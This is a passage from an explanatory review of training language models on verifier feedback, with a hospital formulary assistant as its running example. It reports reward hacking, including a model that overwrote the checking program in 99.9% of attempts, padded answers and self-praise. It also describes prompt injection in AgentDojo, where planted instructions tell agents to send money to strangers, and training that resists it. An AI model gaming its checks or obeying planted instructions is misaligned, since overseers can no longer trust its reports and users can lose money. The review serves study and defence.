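In the ideal formula, two right answers that the verifier accepts equally often stay in the same proportion to each other. But a right answer in an unusual form, which the verifier sometimes rejects, becomes slightly less common each round, and rare answers can also disappear by chance when a round samples only a few. GRPO reduces variety further, because in Rad and colleagues' analysis, whichever right answer starts out most common eventually displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that 16 answers by a small Qwen model to a competition problem opened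 in an average of 15.6 different ways before training and 3.2 after GRPO.

The hospital should be concerned if the assistant stops recommending suitable alternatives, though it may not mind if every answer opens the same way. Suppose four drugs on the list suit most patients with heartburn, but after several rounds the assistant recommends only one of them. If the hospital then drops that drug, the next run starts from a model that almost never names the other three.

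Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model through 20 passes over the same 7,500 problems, with the model generating new answers on each pass. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but first-attempt success on a separate test stayed at about 72%. On two harder tests, the remaining 15 passes barely raised average first-attempt success, from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

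### New problems keep the loop going

Repeating the loop on the same questions with the same verifier brings in no new information. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, changed the questions instead. Their model writes programs in Rust together with proofs, and a tool called Verus checks that each program meets a formal specification for every possible input. Whatever Verus accepts does meet its specification, so false acceptances are not a concern. Each round goes like this:

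1. The solver, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, makes ten attempts at every specification.
2. Verus checks them, and the original model is fine-tuned on one verified solution per specification.
3. The pass rates sort the specifications into easy, medium, hard and impossible.
4. A proposer sees examples with these labels and writes new specifications at each level.
5. Verus discards malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool for the next round.

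These are the shares of problems solved within one attempt and within ten:

| Test | Prompting only | Loop on fixed problems | Loop with new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1% / 63.4% | 34.5% / 63.4% | 65.6% / 80.1% |
| MBPP | 6.5% / 24.6% | 3.8% / 22.6% | 36.8% / 53.7% |
| HumanEval | 7.2% / 18.0% | 5.6% / 14.8% | 19.1% / 25.2% |

On the first test, the loop with fixed problems helped the model solve more problems on its first attempt, but not within ten attempts. The loop with new problems improved both results. The loops in this table started from each test's own specifications, though not from any solutions, so their scores are somewhat inflated. When Wilf and colleagues started only from Dafny2Verus, the loop with new problems still solved 25.3% of MBPP and 16.2% of HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% of each for the loop without new problems.

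New problems help because learning carries over from one question to another, which the formula for a single question ignores. Solving a slightly easier problem can raise the chance of solving a hard one from almost zero to a level the next round can improve on. This also explains why working in rounds helped. The model solved 42.3% of Dafny2Verus at the first attempt when 1,000 new problems were written in five batches with training in between, compared with 21.0% when the same number were written all at once.

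The verifier mattered most. Training on every solution, verified or not, cut the score on Dafny2Verus from 65.6% to 31.8%, while removing the difficulty labels cut it only to 60.2%. This fits a pattern in the survey by Chen and colleagues, where self-training improves models more when the check is stronger. Formal verifiers are the strongest check, and a model's opinion of its own work is the weakest. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) used a similarly strict check, a program interpreter that supplied the answers to problems the model had proposed itself. After training on these problems, the four-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam.

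The hospital can do the same for its formulary by inventing patients and making altered versions of the list each round, and the code will check all the answers. The hospital should aim for questions the assistant gets right some of the time. New questions about contraindications take more work to write, because the judge needs reliable facts about each case.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

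Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models without RLVR training overtook their RLVR-trained versions when both had many attempts, and concluded that RLVR doesn't extend what a model can do. Rad and colleagues' equation supports that conclusion, since an answer that starts with zero probability never gains any. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models and concluded that training had changed which outputs they were likely to produce without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors.

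Chen, Zheng and colleagues think the falling pass@256 hides gains. During training, their model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, using a version of the objective that still provides a training signal in such cases, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder tests.

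However, failing 256 times doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Some of the "new" abilities may have existed before but appeared too rarely to notice.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on worked solutions mainly sharpened the model, whereas applying it directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Even where variety falls, sharpening doesn't fully explain the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, making the untrained model favour its most likely answers didn't consistently reproduce the gain from training, but replacing a small fraction of its word choices recovered most of it.

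A model's reliability and reach can improve in different rounds of a loop. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports a small example from another field, in which a model repaired faulty workflow records and trained on the 16 repairs that a verifier accepted. Its reliability, measured by first-attempt success, rose from 10 to 21 of 48 new cases. Its reach, measured by how many cases it could repair within 32 attempts, rose only from 10 to 13 of 32. After the model trained on 14 more accepted repairs, its reach rose to 22 of 32, and it lost none of the cases it could already repair.

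If the assistant already explains contraindications properly half of the time, the hospital wants it to do so every time, however the dispute is settled. The dispute matters more for questions the assistant always gets wrong. More rounds on the same material are less likely to help with those than corrections, outside demonstrations or easier questions that lead up to the hard ones.

### When to stop

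The most useful signal is a score on questions the loop has never trained on, given by pharmacists or at least by a different parser and judge. With 500 questions and a violation rate of 5%, chance can move the result by about two points either way, so a fall from 5% to 4% in one round could easily be chance. A reasonable rule is to stop after two rounds without a clear improvement and keep the model from the best round, even if it wasn't the last. Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones, so that model needs a final test on questions set aside for the purpose.

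Before stopping, the hospital should use its audit of the verifier to find out why the score has stalled. In the earlier audit, 95% of the accepted answers followed the rule, compared with 80% of all answers, so training on the accepted answers could still raise the score by about 15 points. If the score stalls with a gap that large, the problem is probably in training. If the gap is near zero, more rounds won't help until someone improves the verifier.

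The hospital should measure variety separately. After each round, it can sample 16 answers to each of a fixed set of questions that have several acceptable treatments, and count the different drugs recommended. It should also list the questions that the first model could answer within 16 attempts but the latest model can't. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting these losses because they don't show up in an average score.

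Falling variety is at least as much a reason to change the training as to stop it early. On one of Chen, Zheng and colleagues' harder tests, stopping a variant of their training after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4%, but lowered first-attempt success from 38.5% to 36.3%. Running all 20 passes but skipping problems the model already got right at least six times out of eight gave 77.2% and 37.9%, which is nearly the same pass@256 with a smaller loss in first-attempt success. The hospital could similarly drop routine questions from training once the assistant answers them reliably, but keep them in the test.

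The last sign is the share of corrections that fail the second check, together with the share that pass it but that a pharmacist then rejects. Some increase is normal, because the easy failures disappear first. To check for another cause, the hospital can run the corrector on a saved sample of failures from the first round. If the corrector still repairs those, the current failures are harder. If it doesn't, the corrector has got worse, which can happen when the latest assistant does the rewriting.

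Giving the corrector more attempts is unlikely to help. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) tested repeated self-correction with an unreliable verifier, and Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 53.8% after two attempts to 50.9% after five. Once most corrections fail, another round would mainly train the assistant on answers it already gives.

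## When the model learns to pass the check instead

A rising pass rate can mean that the assistant meets the requirement more often, or that it has learned to pass the check without meeting the requirement. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, or gaming the verifier. Reward hacking has two causes, and a better verifier removes only one.

Suppose the hospital's rubric requires an answer to explain a contraindication, and the judge passes one that only says "use with care in patients with stomach problems". The judge has misapplied the criterion, and a better judge would reject the answer. Now suppose another answer explains the ulcer risk properly, then adds a page of loosely related warnings, two of them false. If no criterion covers false or irrelevant statements, even a perfect judge will give it full marks, so someone has to change the rubric.

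Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated verifier errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades weren't used in training. If the verifier and the panel disagree when grading an answer with the same rubric, the verifier is probably at fault. If the panel's models prefer one answer when they have the rubric and another when they don't, the rubric is probably at fault.

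### What the model learned from a weak verifier

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had a similar rise under the weak medical verifier, so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

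Part of the rise in these percentages could be noise. The verdict on a borderline criterion can flip between checkpoints by chance, and such flips make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The scores are firmer evidence, because the weak verifier's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

HealthBench, graded by a different judge, showed the same pattern. Under the weak verifier, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.316. The model trained with the weak verifier therefore lost about a fifth of its best gain to gaming, though it still ended well above its starting point.

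A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs by the kind of mistake the verifier had made. The three kinds were about equally common:

| Verifier's mistake | Share | What it would look like at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer should name the risk and offer an alternative, but only names the risk |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer suggests paracetamol, and the judge infers a warning about naproxen |
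| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer should warn of bleeding, but says naproxen can upset the stomach |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The grading instructions already included a rule to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so another reminder probably wouldn't help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate questions should help more with the first kind of mistake. For the second kind, the hospital could require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and have a program check that the sentence is in the answer.

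### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign that needs no outside judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it works like this:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives those answers with the rubric in its instructions.
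3. Calculate it again without the rubric, and subtract the first figure from the second.

gap = average log p(answer | question) − average log p(answer | question and rubric)

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with the rubric. That is a good target because even the untrained model did well when it could read the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave it 0.75, while the model trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

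In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The training verifier's scores peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so they gave no reason to stop training early.

This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that training logs alone can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong, because the gap also uses the model's own reading of the rubric. That reading may be wrong, and the gap can't detect what the rubric omits. Under the strong medical verifier, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though the finished model had become worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

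### When the specification leaves something out

The researchers compared that finished model with the untrained one. With the rubric, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
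| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something in the answer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria asking for safety disclaimers that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share it met of criteria about things to avoid fell slightly.

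The 78.4% partly reflects the judges' instructions. The judges had no rubric, but they were told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Their scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of false claims. As answers met more of the criteria that called for including something, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A doctor has reason to care about the number as well as the share, since each false claim could affect a patient. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench's questions, so the damage varies with the questions.

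A stronger verifier reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and didn't try a rubric with more criteria about faults, so they can't show that the lack of such criteria caused the remaining decline. That explanation is still plausible, and the hospital can guard against the problem by having pharmacists compare old and new answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which answers are new.

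An incomplete specification can also make answers too short. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained their corporate model on instructions that a program could check, the reward rose while the answers got shorter. In one case, the instructions required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans do. The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line. The program correctly passed this reply, because the letters spelled the word and the specification didn't require the reply to answer the question.

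They fixed this with a second measure of quality. A stronger model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the average score a reward model gave them became the standard. An answer that passed the program's check gained a bonus of 1 if it beat that standard and lost 0.5 if it didn't. On open-ended Russian conversation, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.9 after this training, up from 92.5, so the answers were no longer empty. On the company's own requests, the model's score fell from 66.0 to 64.3.

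Other rewards in the same project led to other shortcuts. A reward model that favoured long replies led the model to invent extra questions and answer them. A reward for exactly matching the expected tool call made it call tools when none was suitable, until the developers added examples where the right response was to call no tool.

The hospital's equivalent of the seven letters is the reply "please ask a pharmacist", which always passes the formulary check. The specification should therefore require a useful answer whenever the assistant can safely give one.

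### Leaky tests that did little harm

A flawed check doesn't always lead to a worse model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 short tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. The other used about a hundred different tests per task. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points, in advance, then ran each version five times for 400 steps.

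Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests, but on new tasks the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This difference is well within the limit Zhang had set. However, training with either set of tests improved the model by only 2 or 3 points on new tasks of the same kind, so losing about 0.7 points by using the leaky tests, near the top of the interval, would still be a sizeable part of the gain.

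About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the leaky tests failed the stricter ones, and this share didn't grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and found that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because the stricter tests were faulty or a convention was unclear. The untrained model already made most of these mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

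The tasks likely to produce these errors were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the rewarded programs in training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Before it spends anything on training, the hospital can similarly have a stricter judge check the first model's accepted answers, then list the kinds of question where the two judges disagree.

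Two other small models gave similar results, and false passes did not increase in a longer run of 800 steps. Larger models, or models trained for much longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

### Whether the model can find and repeat the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. To exploit an error, a model has to come across it while sampling answers, get more reward from it than from honest attempts, and be able to reproduce it.

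Zhang's experiment seems to have lacked the third condition. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task is useless on the next. In the largest group of wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. When right and wrong programs in the same group both passed, GRPO gave them the same advantage, so it didn't favour the wrong ones. All the passes were false in only about 12% of the groups where any program passed. Padding medical answers, by contrast, earns points on almost every question.

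Planting an error in the reward allows a more direct test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. They tried four features on two sets of tasks. Because they recorded the judge's score without the bonus, they could see when the model started to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality.

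Gaming occurred in six of the eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began around step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Particular words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was much more common in bad ones. A feature that appears in good answers gets rewarded along with them, so the model produces it more often and soon benefits from the bonus. In the two runs without gaming, the feature was probably too rare for the model to find in time.

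Once the model had found a feature, its use usually spread quickly. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The experiment had only six runs, and its bonus of 0.5 was large, since the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as success. Real judges have subtler biases. Still, the experiment shows how much harm a bias can do. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

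The errors that Egashira and colleagues planted in long sums fit the same pattern. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much reward an error earned and how often the model made it at the start. The model did not exploit an error that was rewarded only half of the time, because honest attempts earned about as much.

The exploits that Gupta and Joshi found in less artificial settings also worked on many questions at once. Some models learned stock openings or empty answers that a judge would accept for any question. Others satisfied the literal wording of a test without doing the task, for example by listing each example's label when they were supposed to find the rule behind the labels. Models that could edit the checking program sometimes learned to overwrite it. In one case, 99.9% of attempts overwrote the program and only 1.2% solved the problem. These are the errors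 to look for first, because a single exploit the model discovers can spoil the whole run.

### What the remedies achieved

The strongest evidence is for better verifiers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a strong judge wrongly credited far fewer criteria and roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine. In Zhang's experiment, stricter tests hardly improved the model, but the training score was no longer inflated. This is useful even without a better model, because the hospital relies on such scores to decide whether to continue.

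In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a weak judge harder to exploit. At each training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, so that no shortcut would earn points every time. They used the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a question, which kept the scores comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger model's scores, in per cent:

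| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped late in training, but the science scores still fell by more than 16 points from their best. Stopping at the right time would have helped more, because the best science score with all the criteria was ten points above the late average with half of them left out. The best of many scores is partly luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. For the hospital, it makes sense to have a stronger judge grade a few hundred answers regularly and to stop training when its scores start to fall, with dropout as an inexpensive addition.

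Some rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, so a shortcut can still earn points when one of them is dropped. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. The hospital should never drop its essential criteria, because an answer with an off-list drug could then get the top score. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric's writers forgot.

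*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a second model, the critic, which looks for the point where an answer is most likely to fail. An outside check then tests whether the answer does fail there. If it does, the critic gets the reward; otherwise, the model that wrote the answer gets it. Both models train on the results, so the critic can adapt as the writer's mistakes change.

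They tested this on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check the facts. With Qwen3-8B as the writer, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact and needed nearly six times as many checks. Two further tests with a smaller model show what the method depends on:

| Version | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
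|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic that stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts in place of the check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The fixed critic appears to give the highest share of correct facts, but only because the writer learned to state fewer facts. Training with random verdicts achieved nothing. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished program writer was small, 93.3% against 92.1% on one benchmark, a difference of about two problems.

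A critic could help with contraindications by flagging the one warning most likely to be missing. A drug reference or a pharmacist could then settle whether the patient needs it. This could catch risks that a fixed rubric doesn't mention, but only if the reference or pharmacist can judge them.

Audits use people's judgments directly to check whether accepted answers are right. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the answers passed but only 2.2% were right. They then added a correction, based on audits, that makes wrong accepted answers less likely. It is designed not to slow the rise in acceptance, so that right answers replace the wrong ones. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were right.

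This was an easy case for audits because most of the errors probably had the same form, so correcting some would discourage the rest. Every prompt contained a hint with the wrong opening digits and the right final two. A hospital auditing a quarter of 8,000 accepted answers would also need 2,000 labels in every round. It would do better to audit mainly the kinds of question where two judges disagree.

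A check trusted by the hospital can also replace the usual verifier some of the time. Starting this early is better than waiting until the answers have obviously deteriorated, because Egashira and colleagues' collapsed models needed a perfect checker far more often than those that had only stopped improving.

### Do pass-or-fail signals prevent gaming?

Ball claims in *CAPE* that pass-or-fail signals avoid reward hacking. They do remove one incentive for it. When a score can always go higher, a model can keep raising it by adding disclaimers or length, but an answer that already passes gains nothing from them.

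But some of the worst failures came from pass-or-fail checks. The verifier that looked only at the last two digits gave no partial credit, and nearly every answer that passed it was wrong. Gupta and Joshi also describe a judge that could only accept or reject. Five of ten mathematics training runs that used it collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A pass-or-fail check can still give the wrong verdict, or correctly apply a specification that leaves out something important.

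Ball's own results show the same weakness. Even CAPE's best parser made some mistakes, so an assistant can name off-list drugs and still pass if it happens to phrase the recommendation in a way the parser misses. Ball also advises adding human review where the stakes are high, which implies that a pass-or-fail verdict is not enough there.

CAPE's training method may offer more protection than its verdicts do. It fine-tunes on accepted and corrected answers, so the model has fewer chances to discover an exploit than in hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Each extra round still favours whatever passes most reliably. The experiments above used reinforcement learning or DPO, so they can't show how large the benefit is.

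Ball's claim is nearly true for the formulary if the parser is good and the specification also requires a useful answer, because a lookup leaves little to exploit. But a judge decides whether an answer passes on contraindications, and reducing its judgment to "pass" or "fail" doesn't make the judge any harder to fool.

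## Complete loops and their measured results

A step can work well on its own and still add little to the finished model, so the most relevant evidence for the hospital comes from projects that started with a written requirement, trained a model to meet it, and measured the result. CAPE did this for six kinds of task. Two projects from 2026 did it for AI agents under attack and for planning puzzles.

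### CAPE on rules that code can check

Ball used 109,500 examples, 97,000 of them for training. In three of the six domains, code checked the rules. In arithmetic, the number a model passes to a calculator had to equal the one it had worked out. In programming, the model's code had to avoid unsafe patterns. In question answering, every factual claim had to cite one of the documents provided. All the trained methods started from the same eight-billion-parameter model and had the same computing budget. These are the average violation rates across the three domains:

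| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% |
| DPO on people's preferences | 13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct final answers | 11.6% |
| Constitutional AI with general principles | 10.1% |
| Constitutional AI with specific principles | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the rules' verdicts | 6.2% |
| Iterative DPO on the rules' verdicts | 5.8% |
| CAPE with an open parser | 5.6% |
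| Best of eight answers, no training | 4.5% |
| CAPE with a frontier parser | 2.5% |

Ball's headline figure is an 81% reduction, from 13.1% to 2.5%. The comparison favors CAPE because CAPE trained on the same rules that the test measured, while DPO trained on annotators' choices between answers. Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison because it also learned from the results of checking answers against the rules, which Ball turned into pairs of better and worse answers.

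When Claude Opus 4.5 parsed the answers, CAPE had less than half as many violations as iterative DPO. With the open parser, CAPE's lead shrank to 0.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.3 points across five CAPE training runs. On arithmetic, the two methods tied at 4.1%.

Ball attributes the whole gap between 5.8% and 2.5% to the correction step. This would be reasonable if iterative DPO also used the frontier parser for its verdicts, but Ball doesn't say which parser it used. If it used the open parser, correction accounts for 0.2 points of the gap and the better parser for the other 3.1. Running iterative DPO with each parser would show how much of the gap comes from correction.

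The tests with less data also suggest that the parser matters a great deal. CAPE reached 4.8% with the frontier parser and a random tenth of the training examples, which is better than the 5.6% it reached with the open parser and all the examples. Ball's fitted learning curves level off at 5.2% for the open parser and 2.3% for the frontier one, so longer training would hardly narrow the gap. The hospital should probably improve its parser before paying for more training data.

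Best of eight needs no training and left fewer violations than CAPE with the open parser, but it uses eight times the computation per question by Ball's count.

A model could avoid citation errors by making fewer factual claims, so a low violation rate doesn't show that its answers stayed useful. The only evidence of usefulness is a comparison of overall preference, in which CAPE's answers won 56.1% of the time and DPO's 52.4%. Ball doesn't say what they were compared with. Running DPO on people's preferences after CAPE raised the win rate to 63.7% and the violation rate to 2.9%. A team might accept that trade-off for a citation rule but not for a safety rule.

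### CAPE's rubric scores over three rounds

In the other three domains, trained judges scored the outputs against rubrics on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Soundness of arguments | Validity of proofs | Correctness of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Constitutional AI | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CAPE, round 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
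| CAPE, round 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAPE, round 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The first round raised the average by 0.19, and the next two by 0.05 and 0.04. Training with the code-checked rules alone barely changed these scores, so the judges were necessary.

CAPE trained the model to satisfy the same kind of judges that produced these scores. The judges' scores correlated with expert judgment at 0.84 to 0.87, but a model can learn to exploit the remaining disagreement, as the medical model did under a weak judge. Ball also reports how often the final answer was correct, which is a more independent measure. On that measure, CAPE led DPO after three rounds by 8.3 points on arguments, 10.4 on proofs and 8.7 on programs, so at least part of the improvement seems real. Without the same figures for rounds 1 and 2, we can't tell whether the later rounds improved the answers or only the scores.

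The programming result has another weakness. Its 13,500 examples come from MBPP and HumanEval, which together contain only about 1,100 problems, so many examples must share a problem. Ball doesn't say whether the same problem can appear in both training and testing.

Ball also proposes a "verification-fidelity scaling law", which says that better verifiers predictably produce better models and that verifiers improve as models grow. For judges, the evidence comes from models with one, three and eight billion parameters, which led to final scores of 0.71, 0.77 and 0.83 on arguments. Ball gives an average correlation of 0.93 between verifier accuracy and model quality, but a high correlation is easy to get from three sizes. If the points are evenly spaced, any scores that never fall and aren't all equal have a correlation of at least 0.87. For code-checked rules, Ball reports final results with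 only two parsers. The data make it plausible that a better verifier helps, but they are too few to predict how much a further improvement in the verifier would improve the model.

### What CAPE costs

Ball estimates that adding one requirement with 10,000 training examples costs $10,000 to $16,000 with CAPE and $80,000 to $200,000 with preference training. Most of the difference is the cost of annotation. Ball assumes five comparisons per example at $5 to $15 each and calculates an annotation cost of $50,000 to $150,000. But 50,000 comparisons at those prices would cost $250,000 to $750,000, so the estimate seems to count only one comparison per example.

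That mistake understates CAPE's advantage, but the estimate also omits some of CAPE's costs. It includes $2,000 to $4,000 for writing the rules but nothing for expert labels, although experts labelled 8,000 examples for the three domains that needed judges. Auditing the verifier would add to the cost. The estimate is therefore more accurate for the hospital's formulary than for contraindications.

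Iterative DPO and reinforcement learning on the results of the rule checks don't need preference annotators either. All three methods avoid needing them by checking answers automatically, so this isn't a reason to prefer CAPE to the other two.

### What outsiders can check

Ball names the starting model as Llama-4-8B-Instruct, the open parser as Llama-4-70B, and the judges as Llama 4 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. None of these matches a model that Meta released. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion, and previewed a larger model that was still in training. Meta's download collection, *Llama 4*, contains only Scout and Maverick. All four sizes Ball names exist in the Llama 3 series, so the version number may be wrong. But the error affects every experiment, and nobody can repeat the experiments without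 knowing which models Ball used.

Ball says that a public repository contains the structure for parsed answers, the rule language and the sets of rules. The paper gives the training settings, but the trained models and the full training data are not public. Ball says the data are withheld because they include proprietary medical records, and offers synthetic versions instead. None of the six domains is medical, so the medical data may belong to the separate test that compared CAPE with prompting on a formulary rule. That test's result is the closest to the hospital's problem, but it is among the least documented, because Ball doesn't describe the test's questions or its size.

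The paper also announces CapabilityBench, a public registry that would show which rules each model follows and which it breaks. A model's profile would give the share of test cases that satisfy all the core rules, the share that satisfy the optional ones, and how often the model breaks each rule. The first four sets contain 16 rules for calculator use, safe code, citations and customer support. A profile would help a hospital more than a single score, because the hospital could see whether a model breaks the rules that matter to it. The paper appeared before the evaluation results were available, so CapabilityBench does not independently confirm CAPE's figures. Neither of the two later projects repeats Ball's experiments.

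### Training an agent on its own forbidden actions

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained agents to follow security rules while attackers tried to mislead them. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, travel bookings and office work. Attackers plant instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger, in some of the material the agents read.

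Yu wrote a page of rules for each of the three settings, and a compiler from an earlier project turned them into code. One banking rule forbids a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's history. The code keeps the user's words separate from everything the agent reads through its tools, so text planted there can't pass as a user request.

Code like this usually serves only as a runtime check, and nobody uses its verdicts again. Yu had Qwen3-8B attempt the training tasks, replayed the 2,351 recorded runs through the code, and used its verdicts in two ways:

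1. As a filter, they selected runs that completed the task without a forbidden action. Yu kept at most eight per task, 158 in all, and fine-tuned the model on them.
2. As a source of preference labels, they identified runs on the same tasks that contained a forbidden action. Yu cut each of these off just after the agent's first forbidden step, paired it with a compliant success, and trained on 113 such pairs with DPO.

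To find out what the verdicts contributed, Yu also trained versions whose pairs had the same preferred runs but different rejected ones. These are the results on new tasks under attack, with the runtime check switched off:

| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning on all successes | 35.4% | 5.4% | 30.8% |
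| Fine-tuning on compliant successes | 40.2% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Then DPO against failures with no forbidden action | 41.0% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Then DPO against any failures | 45.1% | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Then DPO against successful attacks | 40.2% | 0.4% | 22.0% |
| Then DPO against runs with a forbidden action | 39.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

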